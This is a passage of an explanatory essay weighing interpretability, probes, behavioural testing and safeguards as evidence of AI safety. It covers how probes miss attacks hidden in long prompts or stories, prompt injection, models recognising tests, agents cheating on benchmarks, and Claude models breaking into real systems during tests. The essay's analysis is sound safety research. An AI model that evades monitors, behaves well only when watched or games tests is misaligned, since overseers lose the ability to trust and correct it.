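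Interpretability might still have made these models safer by changing how Anthropic trained them. A company could use it to find and correct a bad tendency early, and then have nothing dramatic to report at release. To show that interpretability helped, the company would have to publish what it found, what it changed, and whether ordinary testing had already found the same problem.

### Probes in production

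In their *Loss of Oversight* report, Taylor and colleagues found that developers were starting to use simple probes in production, while more advanced ways of reading a model's internals remained experimental.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds probes to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. Researchers collect prompts that experts have labelled as attacks or harmless, and run them through Gemini. At a layer in the middle of the network, they record a list of numbers, x, for each token. They then train the probe to find a list of weights, w, that gives attacks high scores. In the simplest version, the score for a prompt with n tokens is an average:

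score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This takes very little extra compute, because Gemini already computes the activations to answer the prompt.

If someone hides one malicious request in a million tokens of ordinary code, the harmless tokens outweigh it in an average. The simple probe, which averages over all the tokens, missed 99% of such attacks. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average.

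The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to do the same job.

| | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
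| Attacks disguised within a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Overall, the improved probe did somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and better than the cheaper Flash-Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. This comes closer than any other evidence to the comparison needed to test the safety claim. For what it costs to run the probe on all its traffic, a developer could have a language model check only a tiny fraction. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini products, but the published figures come from test data and don't measure how many attacks the probes have stopped.

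Probes are also a limited kind of interpretability. A probe's alarm doesn't show why a prompt is dangerous, and the probe can detect only the kinds of problem its builders labelled. To build one for misread claims, the home insurer would need many examples of misreadings and access to the reading agent's activations. It would probably have neither if it rented the model from another company.

Anthropic uses probes in Claude Code to check the web pages and files an agent reads for instructions planted by attackers. If incoming material looks suspicious, the agent receives a warning with it. Outside testers tried 72 such attacks ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded.

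Without the safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If this average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be luck. Auto mode's classifier was also running, so even a larger improvement wouldn't have shown what the probe contributed.

### One harmful session in 10,000

Like a monitor of written reasoning, even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise more than 100 false alarms for each harmful session it catches. The 1% figure is close to the improved Gemini probe's false-alarm rate on ordinary requests.

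A million sessions would include 100 harmful ones, and the probe would catch 95 of them. It would also wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900, or 1%. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be correct. A company that blocked every flagged session would turn away more than 100 innocent users for each harmful one, and staff who reviewed every flagged session would soon stop expecting to find harmful ones.

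A second check by a language model can fix much of this. Running the model on a million sessions is too expensive, but the company could afford to run it on the 10,094 that the probe flagged. The table is based on the assumption that the model also catches 95% of the harmful sessions it checks.

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
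| Probe, then a model that repeats 1% of its false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Probe, then a model that repeats 20% of its false alarms | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |

The middle row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The bottom row is probably more realistic, because both checks may flag a student's question about a famous hack as an attack. The benefit of the second model depends on how well it does on the cases the probe misclassified, and its accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to that.

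The second model never receives the five harmful sessions that the probe missed. The company should therefore make the probe more sensitive than it would be if used alone, and let the second model remove the extra false alarms. Kramár and colleagues use a variation in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes on the uncertain ones. When it passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

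The problem is worse with agents because a probe may check every tool result. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session with 100 tool results has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Warning the agent, as in Claude Code, is then more sensible than ending the session.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, how a network computes its output. Some of the strongest criticism of it has come from researchers in the field. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including unfamiliar kinds. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

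The best reply is that this test involved finding something the researchers had already defined. Researchers with labelled examples of what they want to find can train a probe directly, but a sparse autoencoder may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers used one to identify the features whose activity in tests of misbehaviour had grown most over training. One of these, labelled "fake or suspicious content", was among the patterns whose suppression made the model behave worse, and nobody had to guess it in advance. However, sparse autoencoders also did poorly on the later benchmarks, which tested this kind of discovery.

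Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers shouldn't promise a dependable way to detect deception. Current tools miss part of what a model computes, and a failure to find deception doesn't prove there is none. But he doubts that behavioural methods will be dependable either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

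Even a weak layer of testing can be useful. In a hypothetical example, behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses half. Together they miss only 10%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. Something similar happened in the sandbagging game, where the probes reacted to Cedar, the model that the behavioural tests had cleared. Adding a layer also causes more false alarms, and auditors who don't trust a tool won't benefit from it.

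In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of mechanistic interpretability research had produced little of practical use, and that a huge network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. People may not be able to understand an AI neuron by neuron, just as they don't predict the weather by following individual molecules. They would rather researchers start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity and learn to detect and control those.

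A reader can accept most of this and still want to look inside models. Probes and the subtraction of "real" from "fictional" activations both work on large-scale patterns, so the methods with the best record are roughly the ones that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Their argument is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation. An engineer who wants to know whether old stains sway the reading agent needs a much smaller explanation, and the complexity of the whole network doesn't rule one out.

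If Nick Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main meaning, that could weaken the argument about complexity. But it wouldn't be evidence about safety until someone used those meanings to catch a fault that testing had missed.

### What a field study would need

No published field study appears to have shown that organisations using interpretability have fewer incidents. The closest is Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions with and without auto mode, but it wasn't randomised, and it covered all of auto mode's safeguards together.

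A developer could test whether a probe reduces harm by running it on every session but letting it intervene in a random half. In the other half, the probe would only record its alarms. All other safeguards would stay on in both halves, so the study would measure what the probe adds to them. Reviewers would then judge whether each session had caused harm, without knowing which half it came from.

If one session in 10,000 causes harm and the probe prevents half of these cases, the study would need roughly half a million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The home insurer could never collect that many from its own claims, but a company with a billion users could do so very quickly. Finding the harm would be harder, because reviewers can't count a wrong refusal that nobody has noticed.

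## Can testing and safeguards replace interpretability?

A field study like that would measure whether a probe prevents harm without explaining how. Doctors similarly used aspirin long before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that hospitals should judge an AI by carefully testing its accuracy in a particular use, and that requiring an explanation could mean giving up accuracy that would help patients.

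Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. They once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. Doctors learned that two of these drugs were harmful only in 1989, when a trial found that patients taking them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

The insurer could do the same by giving its agents and its claims handlers the same claims and counting the wrong refusals. If the agents make fewer, customers are better off with them, even if nobody knows why "burst" sometimes becomes "slow leak". The insurer already employs claims handlers because of their records, without being able to inspect their brains. Interpretability also looks like a weak alternative at present, since tools for examining a model's internals have rarely beaten good behavioural tests.

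### Models anyone can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to using an opaque model when a readable one would perform as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin describes a list of three rules that is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can check the prediction by hand and object to how the rules treat young men.

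A readable model can also expose a mistake that raises its score on an accuracy test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable one learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same thing or something worse. A trial in which the model chose whom to send home would also have exposed the error, but only by putting patients with asthma in danger.

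Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences. The reading agent has to interpret photographs and emails, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can do the work of a general-purpose agent. Rudin's proposed rule would forbid an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well, so it wouldn't forbid the model this agent uses.

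It might forbid the policy agent, though. Once someone has recorded the cause and date of the damage, an ordinary program could apply the policy's exclusions, and an engineer could read every line of the program. The insurer would then have one fewer opaque model. But the program would still refuse the burst pipe claim, because the recorded cause would still be "slow leak".

### What a clean record proves

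For the reading agent, then, the insurer has to rely on testing. Suppose the agent fails on a share p of claims, independently each time. The chance of n claims in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians look for the p at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

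p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 claims without a failure support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 claims without a failure. If the agent fails once, it needs about 47,000 claims.

Someone also has to work out the right answer to every test claim. At ten minutes each, 30,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. If claims handlers get 1% of the answers wrong, the answer key would contain about 300 errors, while an agent that fails once in 10,000 claims would make about three. The handlers would have to recheck every disagreement, and they'd still miss any mistake they shared with the agent.

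A record may also look clean because nobody noticed the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts of models with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. If reviewers notice only half of an agent's failures, the upper bound that the rule of three gives for its failure rate doubles, from 3/n to 6/n after n runs with no observed failures.

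### Where agents break the assumptions

The rule assumes the trials are independent. If the insurer makes its 30,000 test claims by editing 3,000 old ones in ten ways each, an agent that handles one version will probably handle the other nine. A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each claim and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 claims are equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones, and the lowest failure rate the insurer can support is about 1 in 1,800. In real use, agents may also share a memory or exchange messages, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, so one failure can lead to hundreds.

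Test claims also have to resemble real ones. Last year's claims won't include those from next year's storm. Jenkins and colleagues also note that agents behave differently when chained together than when people evaluate them alone. Al-Refai and colleagues discuss a remedy from vehicle safety called the operational design domain, which specifies the conditions in which a system should work. The system must detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback, such as passing the claim to a person. A car's designers can specify roads and weather, but specifying the conditions for an agent that accepts any email is much harder.

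Fraudsters make testing harder still, because they look for claims the agent gets wrong. An agent that fails on one ordinary claim in 10,000 might fail every time on an invoice forged to fool it.

Success in a test can be misleading too. The US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. An agent that finds the test answers online has shown only that it can search, which won't help with a new customer's problem if the answer isn't online.

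Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the insurer handles 30,000 claims a year and its supplier replaces the model every four months, it will never finish the test on one model. A new instruction, tool or saved note can also change what the agent does. A supplier that updates a model is roughly changing the product and keeping the old test results, which a drug company can't do with a molecule. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when a one-time certificate is enough, what evidence should justify renewing it, and who may suspend it.

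### A drug can't recognise a trial

Language models often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. A drug cannot recognise a trial. Patients may behave differently because they know they are in one, which is one reason researchers often hide from them who is getting the drug.

This evaluation awareness appears to be growing. Anthropic measured a rise to 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and notes that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing anything about it. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

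The effect on the rule of three can be severe. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide any evidence, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If r were 43%, 30,000 clean tests would support a failure rate below about 1 in 5,700. If r were 99%, the same tests would support only a rate below about 1 in 100, and if the agent recognised every test, no number of clean tests would support any bound. Anthropic's 43% isn't a direct estimate of r, because awareness of being tested can change an agent's choice without improving it.

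Whether an agent suspects a test matters less when the failure is an ordinary mistake. An agent that mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak will probably do so either way. The insurer can also run its agents on live claims with the payment system disconnected, so that nothing in the claim marks it as a test. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent would destroy evidence or attack a stranger can't wait for a real opportunity and has to stage one, which the agent may notice. London's comparison with medicine therefore works much better for ordinary mistakes than for misconduct.

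### Comparing models

Even imperfect tests can reveal differences between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%.

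A buyer can avoid the worst models without knowing why they cheat. Anthropic warns that small choices in a test's design, such as the order of possible answers, can change its results (reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Such choices might explain a difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but they are unlikely to explain one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

High cheating scores are more informative than low ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most runs whether or not it recognised the tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra's low score may reflect honest work, awareness that it was being tested, or both. There were also only 25 scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of the situations that tempt agents to cheat, by the rule of three a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 12% of such situations.

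The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16%, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but an insurer whose agent reads emails from strangers should still worry about attackers who keep trying.

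### Safeguards that need no explanation

The insurer could also limit the damage when its agents fail. The simplest way is to restrict what they can do. If agents could pay claims but only a claims handler could refuse them, a misread photograph might delay a claim but couldn't by itself cause a refusal. If 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 claims a year were possible refusals, a handler who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours.

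Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons, but they don't prevent failures within those limits. In this case, the remaining failures are wrong payments and refusals that the handler wrongly confirms, and people who approve agents' work miss many mistakes. The permissions must also be set correctly. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in its own and AISI's testing both to failures of operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

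Making actions reversible helps with mistakes that somebody notices. The insurer could hold large payments for two days and reopen any refused claim on request. But a customer who believes the refusal letter won't request this, and reopening her claim later won't undo damage that happened in the meantime, such as a collapsed ceiling.

A staged release limits how many people an unknown fault can reach. If the insurer starts with 3,000 claims and checks them all, it has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. It would also miss faults that take months to do damage or that appear only when thousands of agents run together.

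An independent check can count refusals without reading individual claims. Suppose the insurer normally refuses 500 claims a year for slow leaks. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 22, so 100 extra refusals would stand out, but ten wouldn't. To find those ten, someone has to compare records with photographs, and a checking model may misread the same photographs. Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

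Insurance can pay for some of the harm from the failures that remain, although it can't undo an injury. This works only if the failures don't all happen at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are unrelated, a liability insurer covering all the companies can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If the companies all use the same model, a single fault could produce 1,000 claims in one year. Liability insurers may respond by excluding such losses from coverage.

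### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both tests and safeguards to assess the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

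Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't redact anything.

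A simple calculation shows why their reason for agreeing matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 2% chance that it could then cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the model becomes so capable that the 2% rises to 50%, the risk grows 25-fold to 1.25%, even though the other two probabilities haven't changed. In practice, the safeguards would probably also fail more often, because a more capable model is better at evading them.

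Failing a test is evidence that an agent can't do something, but only as long as it keeps failing and isn't doing so on purpose. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated R&D have also saturated, meaning that the models now do too well on them to show their limits.

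A low rating will then need another justification. Behavioural tests are weak evidence about an agent that recognises them, and some safeguards have already failed because of a wrong setting. Tools that read a model's internals might provide some of the missing evidence, but they aren't dependable enough yet. A developer may therefore have to restrict or delay a model that it can't show to be safe.

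Outside reviewers could make that conclusion harder to ignore. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomes this but objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR published its criticism of the risk report a month later, so it is evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but it can't stop a release.

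The home insurer has less reason to fear more capable models. A more capable agent should misread fewer photographs, and the insurer can count its mistakes on real claims. Greater capability would be a concern mainly if the agent could also hide its mistakes or act outside the claim, and narrow permissions would limit both.
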